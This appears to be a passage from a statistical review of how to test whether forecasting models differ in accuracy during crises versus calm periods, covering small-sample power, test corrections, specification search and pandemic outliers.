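*Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (Chagas, Bento and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to identify market regimes. It covers daily data from May 2021 to March 2026 on Bitcoin, Ether and five funds that hold US shares, gold or oil. A neural network summarized each 64-day stretch of market data in 64 numbers, and a clustering method sorted the stretches for each asset into three groups. Chagas and colleagues ranked the groups by volatility, falls in price and similar signs of stress, and named them calm, intermediate and stress. They developed this classification on the first 70% of the data and applied it to the last 15%, so later events couldn't influence the definitions.

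They then ranked 16 forecasting methods in three ways. The first was ordinary RMSE. The second was a score for bias within a regime, which divides a method's largest average error in any regime by a mixture of its overall bias and RMSE. The third was a loss that penalizes forecasts for being too low and emphasizes the most volatile tenth of outcomes. These are some of the results for five-day volatility:

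| Method | Rank by RMSE | Rank by regime-bias score | Loss emphasizing high volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 1 | 13 | 0.012 |
| Elastic net (a regression with shrunken coefficients) | 6 | 1 | 0.013 |
| HAR | 8 | 5 | 0.012 |
| Recent volatility, unchanged | 13 | 15 | 0.012 |
| PatchTST (a transformer network) | 16 | 16 | 0.021 |

The most accurate method on average thus had one of the worst bias scores. It underpredicted volatility by 0.006 in the intermediate regime, where actual volatility averaged 0.049. But the methods differed less than their ranks suggest, since the first ten all had an RMSE of 0.025 or 0.026.

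A method can also improve its bias score by being biased in every regime, because overall bias increases the score's denominator. PatchTST and another transformer had the same worst bias, 0.014 in the calm regime, but PatchTST scored 3.49 and the other scored a better 1.36, mainly because it was also biased overall.

The third ranking again raises the forecaster's dilemma because its loss emphasizes days that turned out to be volatile. A forecast that repeats recent volatility ranked 13th by RMSE but matched the LSTM to three decimals on this loss.

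The three rankings measure different kinds of error, and none compares the methods' accuracy in calm periods with their accuracy under stress, so they don't show that the order of accuracy changed between regimes. The regime names are also imprecise, since volatility in the test period averaged 0.047 in the "stress" regime, slightly less than in the intermediate one, which contained more cryptocurrency.

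### Many days from one crisis

Daily data can show quite precisely which model was more accurate during a particular crisis, but they give much less evidence about which will be more accurate in the next one. One-month forecasts made on successive days cover nearly all the same days, so about 85 of them from the autumn of 2008 cover only four or five separate months. Adding 36 other assets helps less than it seems to, because the same collapse in credit was driving most of them.

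Even the stress window has too few useful observations for expected shortfall. If the model is correct, only about six returns in 252 days should fall beyond the 2.5% threshold, and these carry most of the information about how bad the worst days are. A longer history wouldn't help, because the Basel rules fix the length of the window. The theory behind Bauer and Kazak's test, however, assumes that the number of days in each regime grows with the sample.

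The effective sample size depends on the number of separate crises as well as the length of each. Kılıç's 20 years of S&P 500 forecasts cover about 5,000 trading days but only four stress episodes: the financial crisis, the European debt crisis, the COVID-19 shock and the inflation that followed. The quarterly studies of US recessions covered three episodes.

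## What can be learned from a few crisis observations

The quarterly studies of US recessions covered 11 to 14 recession quarters. A calculation gives the smallest difference in accuracy that so few observations can detect.

### The smallest gap a test can detect

The *size* of a test is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. Researchers usually aim for a size of 5% and a power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 80%. The average of n independent loss differentials has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single differential. A two-sided test rejects when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true mean has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The smallest detectable gap, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

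$$\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2.80}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Detecting a mean differential of half a standard deviation takes about 32 independent observations. With ten stress quarters, the differential must be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to be detected.

Neighbouring crisis quarters usually resemble each other, which makes matters worse. If each differential has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further quarter, n observations are worth about n(1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or a third as many independent ones. Ten quarters are then worth about 3.3. (That formula is for long runs. For a single run of ten quarters the exact figure is 3.8.)

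| Stress quarters | Detectable gap if independent | Detectable gap with autocorrelation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

These figures understate the detectable gap in small samples, because they use the normal distribution and treat σ as known. When researchers estimate σ from the same ten observations, the detectable gap is 1.0 standard deviations with a t-test instead of 0.9. The difference grows quickly as the sample shrinks. With three recessions, each counted as one observation, the detectable gap is 1.6 standard deviations under the normal formula but 3.3 with a t-test.

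Gaps this large are rare. The term spread's advantage in months of weak growth had a t-statistic of 3.8 over roughly 225 months, which implies a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. With ten independent months, a test would detect a gap of that size only about 12% of the time. Significant gaps found in small crisis samples are also usually overestimates. In this example, the average of ten months would have to reach 0.62 standard deviations to be significant, two and a half times the true gap.

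More data from calm periods hardly help to detect a change in relative accuracy. Siliverstovs and Wochner had 14 recession quarters and 120 others. If the differentials were independent and equally noisy in both phases, the smallest detectable difference between the phases would be 0.79 standard deviations. Doubling the number of calm quarters would reduce it only to 0.77.

Autocorrelation can also come from the benchmark. A forecast that inflation will always be 2% may be too low for years in a row, so its loss differentials against a better forecast hardly change from one quarter to the next. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that the Diebold–Mariano test loses power as such dependence gets stronger. For euro-area inflation, the test failed to reject equal accuracy between an autoregression and two naive benchmarks, even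 at short horizons where the benchmarks were less accurate. A good forecast's advantage may therefore be harder to detect against a poor benchmark than against a nearly equal rival. Beyond a certain degree of dependence, the test starts to reject equal accuracy even when it holds, and can no longer distinguish equal from unequal accuracy.

### Tests that reject too often

Small samples also produce too many false positives. Odendahl and colleagues simulated pairs of forecasts that were equally accurate in every period, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected equal accuracy in 5% of the samples. With 50 forecasts, their threshold test rejected it in 10% to 14% of samples, depending on the statistic and the estimation window. The rate fell to 7% to 9% with 100 forecasts and about 6% with 1,000. With 50 forecasts, the smaller regime may contain only seven or eight. The simulated data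 were independent normal draws, without the clustering and fat tails of a real crisis.

A false positive rate of 14% instead of 5% can make most of a test's findings false. Suppose that 20 of 100 comparisons involve a real difference and that the test detects 40% of those, which gives eight correct findings. At a false positive rate of 5%, the other 80 comparisons add four false findings, so a third of all findings are false. At 14%, they add about 11, so about 11 of 19 findings are false.

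Longer horizons make false rejections more common in small samples, because successive forecasts overlap and the test requires estimating more covariances from the same data. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, simulated Giacomini and White's test with the latest known differential as the state variable. With 25 forecasts, the test rejected a true null about 11% of the time one period ahead, 25% three periods ahead and 40% twelve periods ahead.

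David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a simple correction in 1997. For n forecasts made h periods ahead, it shrinks the Diebold–Mariano statistic:

$$DM^{*} = DM \times \sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

The researcher then compares the result to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, change the critical value instead. The usual theory assumes that the sample is so large that the estimated standard error is practically exact. *Fixed-smoothing* theory allows for the error in that estimate. One version uses the ratio b of the bandwidth, which limits how far apart two differentials can be and still count as correlated, to the number of forecasts. The two-sided 5% critical value is then

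$$1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3$$

With 128 forecasts and a bandwidth of 5, b is 0.039 and the critical value rises only to 2.08. Another version estimates the variance from the m slowest cycles in the differentials and uses a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For a sample of 14 quarters, the corrections matter much more:

| Method | DM statistic needed for significance at 5% |
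|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.96 |
| 1997 correction, one quarter ahead | 2.24 |
| 1997 correction, four quarters ahead | 2.88 |
| Fixed smoothing, bandwidth of 3 | 2.61 |
| Fixed smoothing, two slowest cycles | 2.78 |

Coroneo and Iacone cite a 2017 simulation study in which the method based on cycles outperformed the 1997 correction. When they applied fixed smoothing to professional forecasts from the United States and the euro area, some of the forecasters' apparent superiority over a no-change forecast disappeared. The euro-area sample had only 44 quarters. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, extended the method to density forecasts, and the tests again had the correct size with few observations.

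These corrections reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence, but they can't add information, so real differences become harder to detect. They also treat the observations as consecutive. The 14 recession quarters came from three recessions years apart, so a formula that allows for correlation between neighbouring observations would pair the last quarter of one recession with the first of the next.

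### Can two forecasts ever be equally accurate?

Another objection is to the null hypothesis of Giacomini and White's test, which is that two forecasts have the same expected accuracy in every period, given everything known at the time. Zhu and Timmermann (2020) argue in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that this is practically impossible when forecasters estimate their models on a rolling window.

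The argument takes two lines of algebra. Let f be the benchmark's forecast, g the model's forecast and y the outcome. The loss differential is

$$(y-f)^2 - (y-g)^2 = (g-f)\,(2y - f - g)$$

Both forecasts are known in advance, so unless they are identical, the expected differential is zero only if the expected outcome is exactly midway between them. If one forecaster predicts growth of 2% and the other 3%, expected growth has to be 2.5%. If both re-estimate their models next quarter and their forecasts move to 1.8% and 2.9%, expected growth has to move to 2.35%, even if the forecasts changed only because of estimation error.

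Zhu and Timmermann also prove that the null fails whenever the expected outcome depends on data older than the estimation window. It therefore fails for many standard models, including the kind of unobserved components model that Stock and Watson used for inflation.

McCracken replied by constructing cases in which the null does hold. In one, a forecaster always predicts zero, another predicts the average of the last R observations, and the expected value of the next observation is always half that average. But McCracken agrees that such cases are very unlikely in economic data. If Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan both forecast inflation, then under the null, expected inflation is always exactly midway between their forecasts. If J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs are also equally accurate in this sense, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs must always make identical forecasts.

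Many useful null hypotheses are never exactly true, but rejecting one can still be informative if the test reliably detects the departures that matter. In McCracken's simulations, however, the test usually rejected false nulls only slightly more often than true ones, unless the sample was very large.

The objection is less damaging to a comparison between regimes, which tests whether the mean differential is zero in recessions and whether it is zero in expansions. Both means can be zero even if the expected differential is nonzero in every quarter. Odendahl and colleagues make this kind of comparison, conditioning on the state variable and not on everything the forecaster knew.

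However, if Giacomini and White's null can't hold, their standard errors can't safely leave out the covariances between periods. Zhu and Timmermann tried the test on simulated data with occasional very sharp falls, comparing a ten-period rolling average with a forecast of zero that was equally accurate on average. With 100 forecasts, Giacomini and White's version rejected equal accuracy 42% of the time, and a Diebold–Mariano test that included the covariances still rejected it 38% of the time. With only mild skewness, both rates were close to 5%.

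They recommend dividing the differentials into a few long blocks, averaging each block, and running a t-test on the averages. With two blocks, this test rejected 9% of the time in the case with sharp falls. But the t-statistic then has to exceed 12.7, so the improvement in size comes with a large loss of power.

### Text from company reports against a financial index

*Words Matter* (Isler, 2025), a study of recession forecasts, illustrates these limits. It forecasts US *growth-at-risk*, the rate that output growth should fall below only 5% of the time. One predictor is a weekly index built from 766,847 annual and quarterly company reports filed between 1994 and 2024. Isler compares the shares of positive and negative words in each report with those in the same company's report a year earlier, then averages the changes, giving large companies more weight. The rival predictor is the Chicago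 Fed's financial conditions index.

The loss function suits a forecast of the 5th percentile of growth. The loss is 0.95 times the shortfall if growth falls below the forecast, and 0.05 times the excess if growth is higher.

| | Company text | Financial index | Reduction in loss | DM statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 0.889 | 1.296 | 31% | −1.452 | 0.077 |
| Recession quarters | 12.996 | 14.735 | 12% | −0.992 | 0.251 |

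Isler lists the recessions of 2001, 2007–2009 and 2020 as the test periods. But the reports start in 1994 and each model needs 80 quarters of data, so the forecasts can't have started before 2014. That leaves only the first two quarters of 2020 for the test. The p-value is consistent with this, because a statistic of −0.992 gives 0.251 in a one-sided t-test with two observations.

With two observations, the t-statistic is the sum of the two differentials divided by the difference between them. If Isler used the ordinary formula, the published figures imply that the text model gained about 3.5 in one quarter and nothing in the other. The statistic is then close to 1 however large that gain is. The result would have been significant at 5% in a one-sided test only if the smaller gain had been at least 73% of the larger one.

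The result therefore doesn't establish that company text forecasts recessions better. If the two models were equally accurate, a lead this large relative to the noise would occur about a quarter of the time. The result is no evidence of equal accuracy either, because a model with a big real advantage could easily have produced the same two numbers. The average gain was 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about −21 to 24. Isler says that the recession result is not statistically significant and that the number of recession quarters limits its power, but still concludes that it "reinforces" the value of the text index.

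The figures for all quarters are more informative, though a one-sided p-value of 0.077 is modest evidence. If there were about 40 forecasts, the two recession quarters account for roughly 75% of the text model's total loss but only about 20% of its gain over the financial index. The rest of the gain came from other quarters, including the rebound in late 2020.

### Searching for a favourable crisis

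Isler tried four estimation windows and four lag lengths, and chose 80 quarters and eight lags because that combination performed best. The p-value of 0.077 is not adjusted for this choice. The window length also determined which recessions the forecasts could cover. With a 40-quarter window, they could have started in about 2005 and included the financial crisis.

Researchers make many such choices, often without thinking of them as a search. Three definitions of a crisis, five thresholds, four starting dates and eight models make 480 possible comparisons. If no model has a real advantage, correctly sized tests at the 5% level will produce 24 significant results on average. Correlation between the tests affects how those results cluster, but doesn't change the average.

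Picking the best of many models is most misleading in the regime with the fewest observations. If 20 models are exactly as accurate as the benchmark and their differentials are independent of one another, the best will beat the benchmark by an average of about 0.19 standard deviations over 100 calm quarters and about 0.59 over ten stress quarters. If the differentials also have an autocorrelation of 0.5, the lead over the ten stress quarters rises to about 1.0. A researcher who picks the best performer in each regime will therefore usually find a "crisis model" with a large lead, even when crises don't change the models' relative accuracy.

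The start date of an evaluation can by itself change which model appears more accurate. Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, forecast the daily variance of IBM's share returns with two GARCH models, one with normal errors and one with fat-tailed errors. They varied the start of the evaluation period across up to 1,500 days of forecasts. A Diebold–Mariano test favoured the normal-error model for some start dates and the fat-tailed model for others, and it found no significant difference for many.

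Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue, and separately Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann, proposed corrections for this in 2012. Their tests search over all the starting dates, take the most favourable result, and compare it with a higher critical value. Like the threshold test's correction, these account only for the search they were designed for.

Richter and Smetanina avoid choosing a starting date by using nearly all the data and dividing each expected differential by an estimate of its current standard deviation. This keeps a few noisy periods from dominating the result, but it also gives crises less weight. Their test is therefore more useful for judging overall accuracy than for detecting whether the ranking changed in a crisis.

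### What the pandemic does to an average

US output fell at an annual rate of about 28% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at a rate of about 35% in the third. A forecaster who always predicts 2% growth usually misses by around two points, for a squared error of about 4. The same forecaster would have missed the second quarter of 2020 by about 30 points, for a squared error of about 900, as much as 225 ordinary quarters combined.

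Suppose a rival model has an average squared error of 3.6 over 100 ordinary quarters, so its total squared error is 40 lower than the constant forecast's. If it then predicts 3% for the second quarter of 2020, when the constant forecast is 2%, its squared error is 961, which is 61 higher. The loss in that one quarter is larger than the model's total gain over the previous 25 years, even though the two forecasts differ by only one percentage point and both miss by about 30.

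The rebound can have an even larger effect on measured accuracy. After the second-quarter collapse, an autoregression with a mean of 2% and a coefficient of 0.3 would have forecast third-quarter growth of −7%. Its squared error would have been 1,764, against 1,089 for the constant forecast. With an advantage of 0.4 per ordinary quarter, the autoregression would need more than 1,600 such quarters to make up the difference of 675.

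A significance test doesn't protect against this. If one differential, X, is so large that the others are negligible, the average and its standard error are both about X/n in size, so the t-statistic is close to 1 or −1 however large X is. The outlier can determine which model has the lower MSFE without making the difference significant, and it can make a previously significant difference insignificant. In the example, if the ordinary differentials have a standard deviation of 1.5, the rival's advantage has a t-statistic of 2.7 before the pandemic and −0.3 after one pandemic quarter is added. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) addresses this problem of detecting forecast breakdowns in very small samples.

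The same quarters also distort the models. If the autoregression has a coefficient of 0.3 when estimated on 100 ordinary quarters with a variance of 5, adding the four quarters of 2020 changes the coefficient to about −0.2. In every later forecast, an above-average quarter would then lower the prediction for the next quarter instead of raising it.

Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri keep the pandemic months in the data but allow for much larger shocks in them. In their monthly vector autoregression, separate factors multiply the size of the shocks in March, April and May 2020, and the extra volatility then fades at an estimated rate. The extreme months therefore have little influence on the coefficients. Lenza and Primiceri found that dropping those months can be acceptable for estimating coefficients but greatly understates forecast uncertainty.

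Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song dropped a few extreme months when estimating a vector autoregression on monthly and quarterly data. The model forecast the second quarter of 2020 badly, but afterwards it was about as accurate as the median professional forecaster. They consider dropping such months a promising alternative to modelling the outliers.

Both methods deal with estimation, so researchers still have to decide how to score the pandemic forecasts. Leaving them out tests the models only on milder recessions, while including them makes the result depend mainly on two or three quarters. Absolute errors reduce this imbalance, since a miss of 30 points then counts as much as 15 ordinary quarters, compared with 225 under squared errors. Reporting the results both with and without 2020 is most informative, because readers can see whether the ranking depends on that year.

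### Borrowing evidence from other countries and variables

Only four US recessions began between 1990 and 2020, so waiting for a large sample would take generations. Researchers can instead combine data from several countries, industries or economic series. Ritong Qu, Allan Timmermann and Yinchu Zhu developed tests for such panels that can, under some conditions, compare the accuracy of two sets of forecasts in a single period. They applied the tests to stockbrokers' forecasts of company earnings.

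How much pooling helps depends on how much the loss differentials have in common. If every pair of N countries has a correlation of r, the N differentials in one quarter are worth

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 20 countries and a correlation of 0.1, that is 6.9. With a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.9, and no number of countries can raise it above 2. Ten stress quarters in 20 countries would then be worth about 6.3 independent observations instead of 3.3, and the smallest detectable gap would fall from 1.5 standard deviations to 1.1.

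A shared shock is a problem for only some questions. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu also have tests of which forecaster did better given the common shocks that occurred. With data from 20 countries, these tests can compare forecasters fairly precisely for 2008. The results are much weaker evidence about the next crisis, which may bring a different shock. Banking crises that struck at different times, such as those in the Nordic countries and Japan in the 1990s, give more independent evidence than 20 countries in 2008. But pooling crises from different times assumes that a model's advantage is similar in, for example, Sweden in 1992 and the United States in 2008.

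### Making a small sample harder to misread

Leaving out one episode at a time is easy and often revealing, as ending the oil forecasts in 2007 was. Suppose a model's average gains in three recessions are 3.5, 0.2 and −0.1, for an overall average of 1.2. Without the first recession the average is 0.05, while without either of the others it is 1.7 or more. The evidence for the model therefore comes from one recession, however many quarters it lasted. A result that holds whichever episode is left out is more credible, though it may still rest on two similar episodes. Researchers should leave out whole episodes, because dropping single quarters keeps most of the same crisis in the sample.

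Researchers can avoid much of the search problem by fixing the rule before the next crisis, as Stock and Watson nearly did with their 1.5-point threshold. A complete rule specifies the two forecasts, the loss function, the horizon, the state variable and its cut-off, and the data release used to judge the result. The next crisis then provides one test with an ordinary critical value. That is still only one episode, and the US has recently had only about one recession a decade. A fixed rule is more useful when researchers apply it to many countries at once, or to financial stress that happens more often than recessions.

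In the meantime, a forecaster can shrink the crisis estimate towards the overall average. If the estimated gain in a crisis has a standard error of s, and true gains typically differ between regimes by τ, the best weight on the crisis estimate under normal assumptions is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose the average gain over all periods is 0.1, and the estimated gain in crises is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.8. If τ is 0.4, the crisis estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and the shrunken gain is 0.32. The forecaster would then rely somewhat more on the model in a crisis without switching to it completely. Two regimes are too few to estimate τ well, so it has to come from other variables and countries, or from judgement. If τ is too small, shrinkage will hide a real change in the ranking.

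Reporting confidence intervals is the simplest remedy, and it would prevent many misreadings of insignificant results. With ten stress quarters and an autocorrelation of 0.5, an estimated gain of 0.5 standard deviations has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.6. The data are therefore consistent with a model that is clearly worse in crises and with one whose gain is three times the estimate. Even this interval is too narrow, because it uses the normal approximation. Two forecasts can be shown to be nearly equal only if the whole interval is close to zero. If "nearly equal" means within a quarter of a standard deviation, this requires at least 62 independent observations, even when the estimated gap is exactly zero.
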